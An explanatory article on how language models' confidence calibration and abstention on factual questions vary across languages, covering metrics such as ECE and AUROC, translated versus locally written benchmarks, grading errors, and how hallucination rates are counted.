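# Calibration and Abstention of Language Models on Factual Questions Across Languages

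## What calibration and abstention mean when a question is asked in several languages

People use large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting one word after another, to look up facts in many languages. Whether users can rely on the answers depends partly on calibration and abstention. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches the share of those answers that are right. Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks knowledge or certainty. Both can change when the same question is asked in a different language.

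A model may respond differently to the same factual question in two languages. For example, it could be asked "In which year did the Kenyan environmentalist Wangari Maathai win the Nobel Peace Prize?" in English and "Wangari Maathai alishinda Tuzo ya Amani ya Nobel mwaka gani?" in Swahili. Many studies treat Swahili as a low-resource language, meaning one with little text in a model's training data. The model might answer correctly in English (2004) but incorrectly in Swahili (2006). Its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right, may also differ. That number can come from the model's own statement ("90% sure") or from a measurement, such as the probability the model gave to the words it produced. The wording may differ too, with the English reply opening with "I believe" and the Swahili one giving a year without hedging. The model may also say "I don't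 know" in one language and name a year in the other.

A model can fail on one of these counts and not on the others. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded English answers and 18% of its strongly worded Mandarin ones. Its strongly worded answers were less reliable in Mandarin, even though Mandarin is not a low-resource language.

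### Calibration, and how to put a number on it

Calibration is usually explained with a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability of rain they announce, it rains on about that share of the days given that forecast. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) applies the same condition to question answering. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

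No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015 and which appears in *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling* (2019) in this form:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of that bin's answers that are correct, and confₘ the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

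Imagine a model that answers 100 questions in English and the same 100 in Swahili, always at confidence 0.9 or 0.6.

| Language | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy in the bin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0 |
| English | 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Swahili | 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Swahili | 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The English ECE is 0. The Swahili ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. Mean confidence falls 3 points, from 0.78 to 0.75, while accuracy falls 28 points, from 78% to 50%. Someone who saw only the confidence scores would conclude that the model does about as well in Swahili as in English. Average falls in real data tend to be much smaller than in this invented example. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8 across 325 pairings of a model with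 a language.

The Swahili answers are overconfident, meaning that their average confidence is higher than their accuracy. Underconfidence is the reverse. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that ECE cannot distinguish the two, because it uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is overconfident in Swahili and underconfident in German could therefore have the same ECE in both languages but need opposite corrections. Reporting mean confidence minus accuracy as well (here 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25) shows the direction of the error. This signed difference should not replace ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If half the answers are overconfident by 0.2 and the other half are underconfident by 0.2, the signed difference is zero but the ECE is 0.2.

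ECE also depends on the number of bins and the number of questions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used 15 bins in its experiments, and many later studies have used the same number or one close to it. With 100 answers in 15 bins, each bin holds fewer than seven on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model will show a positive ECE by chance. A language with 200 test questions will therefore tend to look worse than one with 2,000. Comparing ECE across languages is only fair with equal numbers of questions and the same bins.

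### Good ranking with bad calibration

Calibration concerns the level of the confidence scores. AUROC is the usual measure of a separate property, whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. In the worked example, AUROC is 0.71 in English and 0.60 in Swahili.

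If every English score of 0.9 becomes 0.99 and every 0.6 becomes 0.95, with nothing else changed, ECE rises from 0 to 0.19. AUROC stays at 0.71 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which is the same as before. A model can therefore rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, can often correct inflated confidence, but it does little for a model whose scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

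A model can also have a perfect ECE and still give scores that are useless for deciding which answers to withhold. If it assigns 0.5 to every answer and gets half of them right, its ECE is 0, but the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. When they asked for a stated confidence score, the scores were meaningful in high-resource languages, but in low-resource ones almost every question got the same score, such as 0.8.

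*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports both patterns on a multilingual multiple-choice test. DeepSeek's ranking was about equally poor in low-resource and high-resource languages (AUROC 0.57 and 0.58), but its calibration was far worse in low-resource ones (ECE 0.37 against 0.17). Qwen 2.5 was worse on both measures in low-resource languages, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.78 and an ECE of 0.27 against 0.17. Recalibrating Qwen's scores in its weaker languages would not fix the ranking problem.

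Many studies also report the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and ranking, and in the worked example it is 0.15 for English and about 0.31 for Swahili. It also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that gives 0.1 to every answer and is right one time in ten scores 0.09, which is better than the English score above, although the model gets few answers right and cannot rank them at all. A lower Brier score in a weaker language therefore does not prove better calibration. For example, *Beyond the Final Layer* reports scores for DeepSeek of 0.16 in low-resource languages and 0.23 in high-resource ones. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. An ECE of 0.37 alone implies a Brier score of at least 0.13, and with 18% of answers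 right and ranking near chance, the ordinary scatter of right and wrong answers should add close to 0.15 more. The study may have used a common variant that computes the score over all answer options, so readers should check which version a table uses before comparing it with another.

### Coverage and selective answering

In selective answering, a system uses its confidence scores to decide which questions to answer and which to decline. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. In the worked example, a system that answers when its confidence is 0.8 or above, and otherwise says "I don't know", has 60% coverage in English and gets 54 of its 60 answers right. In Swahili it has 50% coverage and gets 30 of its 50 answers right. An engineer who chose the threshold on English data would expect one answer in ten to be wrong, but in Swahili four in ten would be.

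A low error rate among the answers given proves little by itself, because a model can achieve it by rarely answering. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the model give its best guess after each abstention, then calculates the share of wrong answers it withheld (the error capture rate) and the share of right answers it gave (correct answer retention). In English, the 0.8 rule captures 73% of the errors and retains 69% of the right answers; in Swahili, both figures are 60%.

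Their results show why both figures are needed. A prompt telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced its coverage from 97% to 29% and the error rate among its answers from 53% to 22%. But the model also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. The same prompt reduced the coverage of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.2%, so that model abstained almost indiscriminately.

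### Abstention and safety refusal

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention broadly, as refusal to answer. It groups the reasons by whether they lie in the query (it is ambiguous, or nobody could answer it), in the model's knowledge, or in human values, as when an answer might do harm. This breadth suits a survey but complicates measurement, because a model that declines to name a drug dose out of caution may know the dose. Zong and colleagues therefore study what they call epistemic abstention, where every question has a verifiable answer and the only reason to decline is weak support for the candidate answer. Here, "abstention" has that narrower sense, and "safety refusal" means declining because a request seems harmful or out of scope.

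Refusals and admissions of not knowing can get mixed up more in one language than in another. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical question answering, counts explicit refusals by four commercial models. GPT-4o refused none of the open-ended questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. With 3,600 responses per model over nine languages, that is about six refusals in Swahili and eight in Zulu, too few to support much of a conclusion, and newer models refused almost nothing. Still, a scorer who counted those refusals as "I don't know" would conclude that GPT-4o was more cautious about its knowledge in Swahili than in English. The *HealMed* count does not separate the two, because it includes any response in which the model explicitly declined and offered nothing of substance, whatever the reason. Anyone comparing languages has to record the reason for each refusal.

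### Why models guess

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, because some answer always has a chance of being right, which gives it an expected score above zero, while "I don't know" always scores zero. They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

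OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanies the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Although o4-mini is slightly more accurate, gpt-5-thinking-mini does much better on a measure from the report on *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models. This measure is the share of questions on which a model abstains, out of those it fails to answer correctly. It is two thirds for gpt-5-thinking-mini and about 1% for o4-mini.

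Training contributes as well. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to errors even when the text contains none, because nothing in the data lets a model infer an arbitrary fact it has barely seen. According to the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem does not address differences between languages, but a fact that English text repeats a hundred times may occur once in Swahili text, or never, so the pressure to guess probably differs between the two. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but grading by accuracy discourages this. Kalai and colleagues infer the effect of scoreboards on training choices from incentives and did not measure it directly, but their experimental results are consistent with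 it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro answer only when two independent attempts agreed. Its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with one point off for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

Their remedy is to state in the question that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 3 points at t = 0.75.

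Such a rule is only as good as the confidence estimates it uses. With t = 0.5, the model in the worked example should answer every question on which its confidence is 0.6. In English, it gets 24 of these questions right and 16 wrong, a gain of 8 points. In Swahili, it gets 20 right and 30 wrong, a loss of 10 points, so it would have scored better by abstaining even though it followed the rule correctly.

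### An English-language literature

A model that knows less is not necessarily worse calibrated. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, in which a small model with no Māori can say that it doesn't know, but a model with some Māori has to judge how confident it should be. Current models have some knowledge of most low-resource languages, so they face this harder task, and there is little research on how they handle it.

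Feng and colleagues (2024) reviewed abstention methods that had been evaluated only in English. When they tested these methods on questions translated into eight high-resource and seven low-resource languages, they found performance gaps of up to 20.5% between the two groups. Most evaluations of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) still focus on English, according to Thoresen and Smart's *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026). *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trains models to abstain on questions about time, lists its restriction to English as a limitation.

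There are exceptions, and not all of them favor English. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tests models on mathematics problems, some of them unsolvable, in English, French and Greek. Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained on almost no Greek, abstained much better in English. Under the standard prompt, two Qwen3 models did better in Greek than in English. They identified more of the unsolvable problems and wrongly abstained on fewer of the solvable ones.

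## Choosing the questions: translated or locally sourced

Researchers who compare calibration across languages can write the questions once, usually in English, and translate them into every language under test. This produces parallel questions, like the English and Swahili versions of the Maathai question. The fact is the same in both versions, so its obscurity cannot explain why a model does worse in one of them. Researchers can instead have speakers of each language write questions from sources in that language.

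Translated questions reflect the interests of whoever wrote the originals. Most questions in an English trivia set are about things English speakers care about, which a Swahili speaker may never ask a model about. Locally sourced questions avoid this problem, but they may not be equally hard in every language. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.1 on easy questions and by 0.4 on hard ones, in both Thai and Japanese. If 70% of the Thai questions are easy and 70% of the Japanese ones are hard, its ECE will be 0.19 in Thai and 0.31 in Japanese (as long as no bin is underconfident), only because the mix of questions differs.

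*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) measured how much this choice affects accuracy. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions about passages from that language's most visited Wikipedia pages, leaving out topics that are famous worldwide. Translators then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions from those languages into English. GPT-4o's accuracy in a single language differed by as much as 22 points between the local questions and the translated English ones, and the local questions were harder in some languages and easier in others. The ranking of the eleven models stayed the same. A translated set may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but mislead about which languages a model is weak in. ECE would avoid this problem only if confidence changed by as much as accuracy, and in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*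 it changed by about half as much.

### Confidence on translated and culture-specific questions

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, tested confidence estimates in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Their "language-agnostic" tasks came from four English datasets covering trivia, school science, common sense and mathematics. GPT-4 translated the questions, then compared the five versions of each one in pairs, for ten comparisons per question. The researchers dropped any question with more than two mismatches. This removed 762 of the 2,000 trivia questions and 360 of the 1,000 science questions, but only one of 1,319 mathematics problems. Linguists then checked 50 questions per language and dataset and accepted between 94% and 100% of the translations. The filtering probably skewed the trivia toward questions that translate easily, which may also be the ones whose subjects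 are known in all five languages.

The researchers used three kinds of confidence score: the probability of the words in the answer, the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and a confidence level the model stated as a number. The table averages over all three scores and all four datasets.

| Model | Measure | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
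| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ECE | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Xue and colleagues' conclusion that English dominates on these tasks holds for calibration, apart from French on Llama-3.1, but language hardly affects how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. On the trivia questions alone, Llama-3.1's probability scores ranked answers better in Thai than in English (AUROC 0.90 against 0.81) but were much worse calibrated in Thai (ECE 0.37 against 0.11). Recalibration could plausibly close such a calibration gap.

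For the "language-specific" task, GPT-4 wrote 200 questions about each of five settings (Britain and the United States; France; China; Japan; and Thailand) and translated them into the other languages. On the 857 questions that remained after filtering, Llama-3.1 was usually most accurate when the language of the question matched its subject, so it answered questions about Japan best in Japanese. Confidence followed the same pattern, more clearly for the probability scores than for the other two measures. Accuracy in English was still good and steady across all five settings.

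The researchers then told the model to identify the culture each question belonged to and answer in that culture's language. This brought accuracy to 79.5% and ECE to 0.10, compared with 77.7% and 0.12 for the best single language. The accuracy gain is about 15 questions, so it is weak evidence for the method.

GPT-4 wrote these culture-specific questions, so they are not locally sourced. They cover what GPT-4 already knew about Thailand, and the models under test probably knew much of it too. The models tested also date from 2023 and 2024.

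### Errors that enter with translation

Even professional translations can contain errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French. One German question asked how many girls are in the scouts, while the English original asked how many are not. The grading script also misread numbers, because French uses a comma as the decimal mark and may write two thousand as 2.000. After the researchers fixed both the questions and the script, the gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. The script change alone accounted for about 10 points.

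Their method for finding bad translations is partly automatic. They put every translated question to several models, and wherever most of the strong models failed, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the question again and check that the facts were unchanged. If the models still failed on the new translation, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the original. They reworded 22 of the 250 English questions. The method misses translation errors when models can still guess the right answer. One German problem had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", and most models solved it anyway.

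This method needs more care with factual questions. Strong models solve nearly all of these mathematics problems in English, so if they all fail one in French, that suggests a problem with the translation. But when they all fail a Swahili question about history, the failure may be the gap the study is trying to measure, and retranslating until the models succeed would hide it. It is safer to have a human translator check the flagged questions and to keep those whose translation is sound, however badly the models do on them.

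An error in a translated question may also come from the English original. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied five English benchmarks that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. One English question said "terrestrial plants" instead of "planets", and the German version kept the mistake, so a reviewer who read only the German would blame the translation. Other errors did come from the translation. A Danish question asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance, and a French one turned "wrong" in the moral sense into "false". After controlling for faults in the English and for whether a model solved the English version, translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points. Among questions that models solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points.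 As in Hupkes and Bogoychev, these effects changed scores more than the ranking of models.

Language models cannot yet replace human reviewers of translations. Thellmann and colleagues had professional linguists mark the errors in 225 translated items and compared the results with those of four language models. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 would mean it marked the same passages as the linguists. The other three scored 0.23 or less.

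A mistranslated question tends to make a model look overconfident. The model may correctly answer the question it was given, with good reason to be confident, but its answer is marked wrong because it doesn't match the answer key. If the confidence scores stay the same, changing the marks on k of N answers can change ECE by at most k/N, because each changed mark moves the accuracy of its bin by 1/n, where n is the number of answers in the bin, and the bin has weight n/N in ECE. So if translation errors reverse the marks on 7% of the French answers, they could produce an ECE gap of up to 0.07, which is the size of the gap between English and French for GPT-3.5 in the table above.

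On average, all eleven models in Hupkes and Bogoychev's study scored lower on machine translations than on human ones, by 2% to 34% of the human-translated score. But in Russian, Swedish and Urdu, the models collectively did better on the machine translations, so applying the same correction for machine translation to every language would be unfair to some.

The strongest models seem to understand questions that are translated well. According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), their errors on a translated mathematics test and a general-knowledge test came mostly from faulty reasoning and missing knowledge, and rarely from misreading the language. This may not hold for small models or for languages with very little text online.

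### Questions written from local sources

For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions in eleven languages, using sources such as national libraries, legal portals, folklore websites and regional forums. Each question has one short answer that was settled by the end of 2023. English has 151 questions, Chinese 150, and the others between 80 and 95 each. The researchers looked for direct English evidence for the 913 non-English questions and found it for 43, or 4.7%. They warn that a model's training data may still contain English versions of the facts their search missed.

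The models answered in the language of the question and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2, in its high setting, was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.34. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model in the study, had an ECE of 0.39. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 0.59 and Qwen3-Next had 0.68. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%.

These are very large errors, and bad grading cannot be the main cause, given the limit from the previous section and a judge that was wrong on only about 2% of a checked sample. But the design probably makes the models look worse calibrated than they would be on ordinary local questions. Writers could try their questions on commercial models before submitting them, and reviewers reconsidered questions that test models usually got right. Both steps favor questions that models get wrong, which lowers accuracy and raises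 ECE unless the models' confidence also falls. The confidence prompt also told each model that it was a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, which may have raised its stated confidence, although the prompt also warned against overstating it. Each ECE covers the whole benchmark, including English, so it cannot be used to compare calibration between languages.

Chen and colleagues also asked the same questions up to 32 times. Their best-case score counted a question as solved if any answer was right, and their worst-case score counted it as failed if any answer was wrong. The two scores moved far apart as the number of samples grew, which they take as a sign that models lack stable knowledge. Some of this gap follows from repeated sampling alone, since a model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 32. Users also can't achieve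 the best-case score, because they would need the answer key to pick out the right sample. Still, the result shows why a single test run is a poor basis for judging confidence, because one lucky answer at 95% confidence looks well calibrated when the other 31 attempts might not.

Language, rather than missing knowledge, explains some of the shortfall on local questions, but it is unclear how much. When Chen and colleagues translated the questions into English, the score rose from 21.1 to 25.5. With web search and the original-language questions, it was 25.9. Hupkes and Bogoychev instead found that models did better in most languages when the question stayed in the local language, by an average of 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Xue and colleagues also found an advantage for the local language. The results may conflict because the studies asked different kinds of questions.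 Facts from popular Wikipedia pages probably occur often in local-language text, whereas models may not know obscure facts in any language. The studies also used different models.

In this benchmark, eight representative models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones. Chen and colleagues note that their Thai and Portuguese questions are easier than average and their Japanese ones harder. So some of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores of 71 in Thai and 53 in Japanese comes from the difficulty of the questions.

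Local questions can also change how models rank. Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked second on SimpleQA and on its Chinese counterpart but eighth on Chen and colleagues' questions. Models also ranked differently on *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of short questions about Korean culture, than on English-centred tests. Hupkes and Bogoychev saw no such change, perhaps because they wrote their English and local questions by the same procedure. In the other comparisons, the questions differed in style and difficulty as well as origin.

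### Translated and local questions in Marathi

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on translated and local questions in a single language, Marathi, which has many speakers but little text in training data. Each model first saw only the question and estimated its chance of answering correctly. It then answered in a separate step, saw its own answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

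The translated questions included 750 from TriviaQA, an English trivia set. Google Translate translated them into Marathi, and native speakers spot-checked the translations. For the local set, three native speakers wrote 201 questions from Marathi news reports. One asks in which part of Nashik the National Green Tribunal halted tree felling in 2022. The table gives the ECE on each set.

| Model | Confidence given | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
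|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4 | After answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's calibration. Kale describes the effect of translation as modest, but it raised Claude's ECE by more than half, which would matter to anyone setting a confidence threshold. The local questions worsened calibration far more in both models. They also made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were correct. For confidence given before answering, AUROC fell from 0.57 to 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.66 to 0.56 for Claude.

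Asking models for their confidence after they answered, rather than before, improved calibration on local questions but not on trivia. On the local set, ECE fell by 0.13 for GPT-5.4 and 0.12 for Claude. Before answering, a model seems to judge local questions much as it judges other trivia, and attempting an answer only partly reveals the difference. This matters for systems that decide, before the model tries to answer, whether to run a web search.

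These results do not establish that Marathi knowledge as such causes the failure. The local questions are about news events, some of them minor, and an English question about a tree-felling dispute in one county might produce the same overconfidence, but Kale had no such English set. The two Marathi sets also differ in size and grading. Native speakers marked the local answers by hand and gave partial credit, while the trivia answers were matched automatically. The smaller set's size alone might add a few hundredths to its ECE. Kale acknowledges that the gap cannot be attributed to locality alone and calls for a matched benchmark.

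### Grading errors that look like miscalibration

Marking a right answer wrong has the same effect as mistranslating a question, because both can cause a confident answer to be counted as wrong. If a grader rejects one right answer in ten in Marathi and none in English, a model that is perfectly calibrated at 0.8 in both languages will score 72% accuracy in Marathi, with an ECE of 0.08. AUROC falls too, because the rejected answers tend to have high confidence.

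Exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, causes many of these errors. Xue and colleagues tried looser rules on 20 answers that exact matching had wrongly rejected. When they accepted any answer that contained the reference or was contained in it, only two were still wrongly rejected. But because all 20 answers were chosen as wrong rejections, the test could not show how often the looser rule accepts wrong answers. For example, it would accept "200" when the reference is "2004".

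Scripts and number formats cause grading errors that do not occur in English. A model that answers the Maathai question in Bengali may write the year as ২০০৪, and a script that looks for "2004" will mark it wrong. Peter and colleagues found that Bengali numerals were the main reason Google's Gemma models did badly in that language. With the corrected questions and grading, the larger Gemma 3 model's score rose from 45.2% to 91.2%. Names cause the same problem. "Solapur" and सोलापूर are the same city, but a reference list in one script will miss the name in the other.

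Models sometimes answer correctly but in the wrong language, such as replying in English to a Marathi question. Kale accepted answers that matched either the English reference or its Marathi translation. This is sensible for measuring what a model knows and how sure it is, but the language of the reply should be recorded separately, since an English answer is no use to someone who doesn't read English.

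Format errors can also make English look worse. Hupkes and Bogoychev could not get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer English questions in a form their script could read, and it scored 4.8% on them. Their measure of the advantage of asking in the local language was 24 points for that model and 6 or less for the others. They recognized the cause and left the model out of their analysis of transfer between languages. If they had also measured confidence, these errors would have looked like extreme overconfidence in English.

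Many studies avoid matching rules by having a language model grade the answers, but the judge may be weaker in the target language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one study it covers, agreement between models and people averaged 0.31 on Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) when the judge scored answers directly, and was lower for Bengali and Odia. When the judge compared pairs of answers, the average rose to 0.49, but agreement was very low for Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

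The judge in the study by Chen and colleagues did much better. It had the narrower task of checking whether a response contains a known reference answer, with instructions to accept aliases, spelling variants and transliterations. Human annotators agreed with it on 98% of 600 responses, and agreement ranged from 95.5% in Malay to 100% in Thai. Each language had 66 or 67 responses, so the difference between Malay and Thai is three responses. The check covered nine languages, not including English or Chinese, and all nine have more training text than many African languages do.

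At a minimum, a multilingual study should give the judge a reference answer with a list of aliases in every relevant script. Speakers of each language should then grade a random sample of answers, including ones the judge accepted, and the study should report the judge's error rate for each language. Grading errors can raise or lower ECE by at most this rate, so readers can tell whether such errors could explain a reported gap.

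### A parallel set and a local set

Hupkes and Bogoychev's design suits calibration as well as accuracy, although they did not collect confidence scores. It requires both English-sourced and locally sourced questions, each asked in English and in the local language.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can cause a difference in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| English-origin questions, in English and in the target language | The facts | Language, translation, grading |
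| Local questions, in the target language and in English | The facts | The same causes, on facts that matter to local users |
| Local questions from each language, in their own language | The way of writing questions | Language, topic and difficulty together |

Researchers can use the parallel questions to test whether the language itself changes calibration. If translators find a question faulty in one language and cannot repair it, the researchers should drop it from every language to keep the sets parallel. Translating the local questions into English helps show whether low accuracy comes from hard questions or from models' weak skills in the language. In MultiLoKo, Bengali ranked 26th of the 31 languages by accuracy on its own questions, but 4th once translators had put every set into English, so the Bengali questions were not especially hard and the models' weak Bengali was probably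 the problem. Russian fell from 7th to 21st.

The local set shows how the model behaves on questions speakers may ask. English needs a local set too, written to the same instructions, or the study will repeat the weak point of the Marathi comparison. Writers should not screen questions against the models under test or closely related ones.

Matching difficulty is harder, and no method is fully satisfactory. Writers can label questions as easy, medium or hard, but one team's "medium" may be another's "hard". Page visits give a rough measure of how well known a topic is, though popular pages get fewer visits in a language with few speakers. The share of native speakers who know the answer is the most direct measure, but it is also the most expensive to collect. With any of these measures, a study can compute ECE within each level of difficulty and then weight the levels equally in every language.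 In the Thai and Japanese example at the start of this section, both languages would then have an ECE of 0.25.

Studies should report results for translated and locally sourced questions separately. In the Marathi study, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of about 0.2 on translated trivia and 0.4 on local questions when confidence was measured before answering. An average of about 0.3 would not describe its calibration on either set. Because small samples raise ECE by chance, 500 questions per language is a better target than the 80 to 95 that most languages have in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

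## Counting right, wrong and declined answers in each language

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Suppose a model gets the same 100 questions in English and in two other languages, B and C. In English it gets 60 right and 20 wrong and declines 20. In B it gets 40 right and 20 wrong and declines 40. In C it gets 40 right and 55 wrong and declines 5. Its accuracy falls from 60% in English to 40% in both B and C, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers in C as in B.

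### Which total to divide by

Researchers divide the number of wrong answers by different totals and call more than one of the resulting rates the "hallucination rate", although each measures something different.

| Measure | Question it answers | English | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ÷ all questions | How often does a user get the right answer? | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | How often does a user get a false answer? | 20% | 20% | 55% |
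| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | If the model answers, how likely is the answer to be false? | 25% | 33% | 58% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | When the model lacks the right answer, how often does it give a false one? | 50% | 33% | 92% |
| Declined ÷ all questions | How often does a user get no answer? | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| (Right − wrong) ÷ all questions | What is the net score if an error costs one point? | +40 | +20 | −15 |

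The model gives false answers to the same share of all questions in language B as in English. In B, however, false answers make up a larger share of the questions it attempts and a smaller share of the questions it gets wrong or declines. Hallucination could therefore be called worse or better in B, depending on which questions are counted in the total.

Someone reading a single answer needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong. The operator of a health information line who wants to know how many false answers it will give per thousand questions needs the share of all questions answered wrongly. The share of failures that are wrong answers rather than declined ones is the best guide to how well a model declines questions it would get wrong. It can understate this ability in strong models, because a model that fails on few questions may fail mostly on those where high confidence was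 reasonable.

None of these measures shows how much the model knows. Suppose the researchers ask for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, and the model gets 15 of its 40 declined questions right in B and 1 of 5 in C. It then has 55 right answers in B and 41 in C, although its accuracy before these extra guesses was the same in both languages. The model was too cautious in B, and it guessed in C despite knowing less.

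With parallel questions, researchers can also cross-tabulate the outcomes to see how the model handled each question it got right in English when asked in another language. In C, only 45 questions ended in a right answer or an abstention, so the model must have given false answers to at least 15 of the 60 it got right in English. The totals for B are consistent with the model abstaining on every question it got right in English but not in B, which would be a much milder failure.

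Dividing by attempts also bases the error rate on fewer answers, so a model that declines often needs more questions for an equally precise rate. With 100 questions, and treating the two sets of answers as independent, the gap between 25% in English and 33% in B is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The gap between B and C is about three standard errors. All of this assumes that each reply contains one checkable answer, but a long reply can mix true and false claims.

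### Errors that double while refusals barely move

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show a model behaving more like C as languages get less well resourced. It links statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. The researchers drew 2,000 facts from it, spread over three tiers of languages, and turned each into a question for GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B to answer from memory.

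| Model | Outcome | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | Refused | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Wrong | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Refused | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

From the first tier to the third, GPT-4o's wrong answers rose by almost 22 points and its refusals by 1.4. In every tier, it refused between 7% and 9% of the questions it did not answer correctly, so it was no more likely to decline instead of answering wrongly as its accuracy fell.

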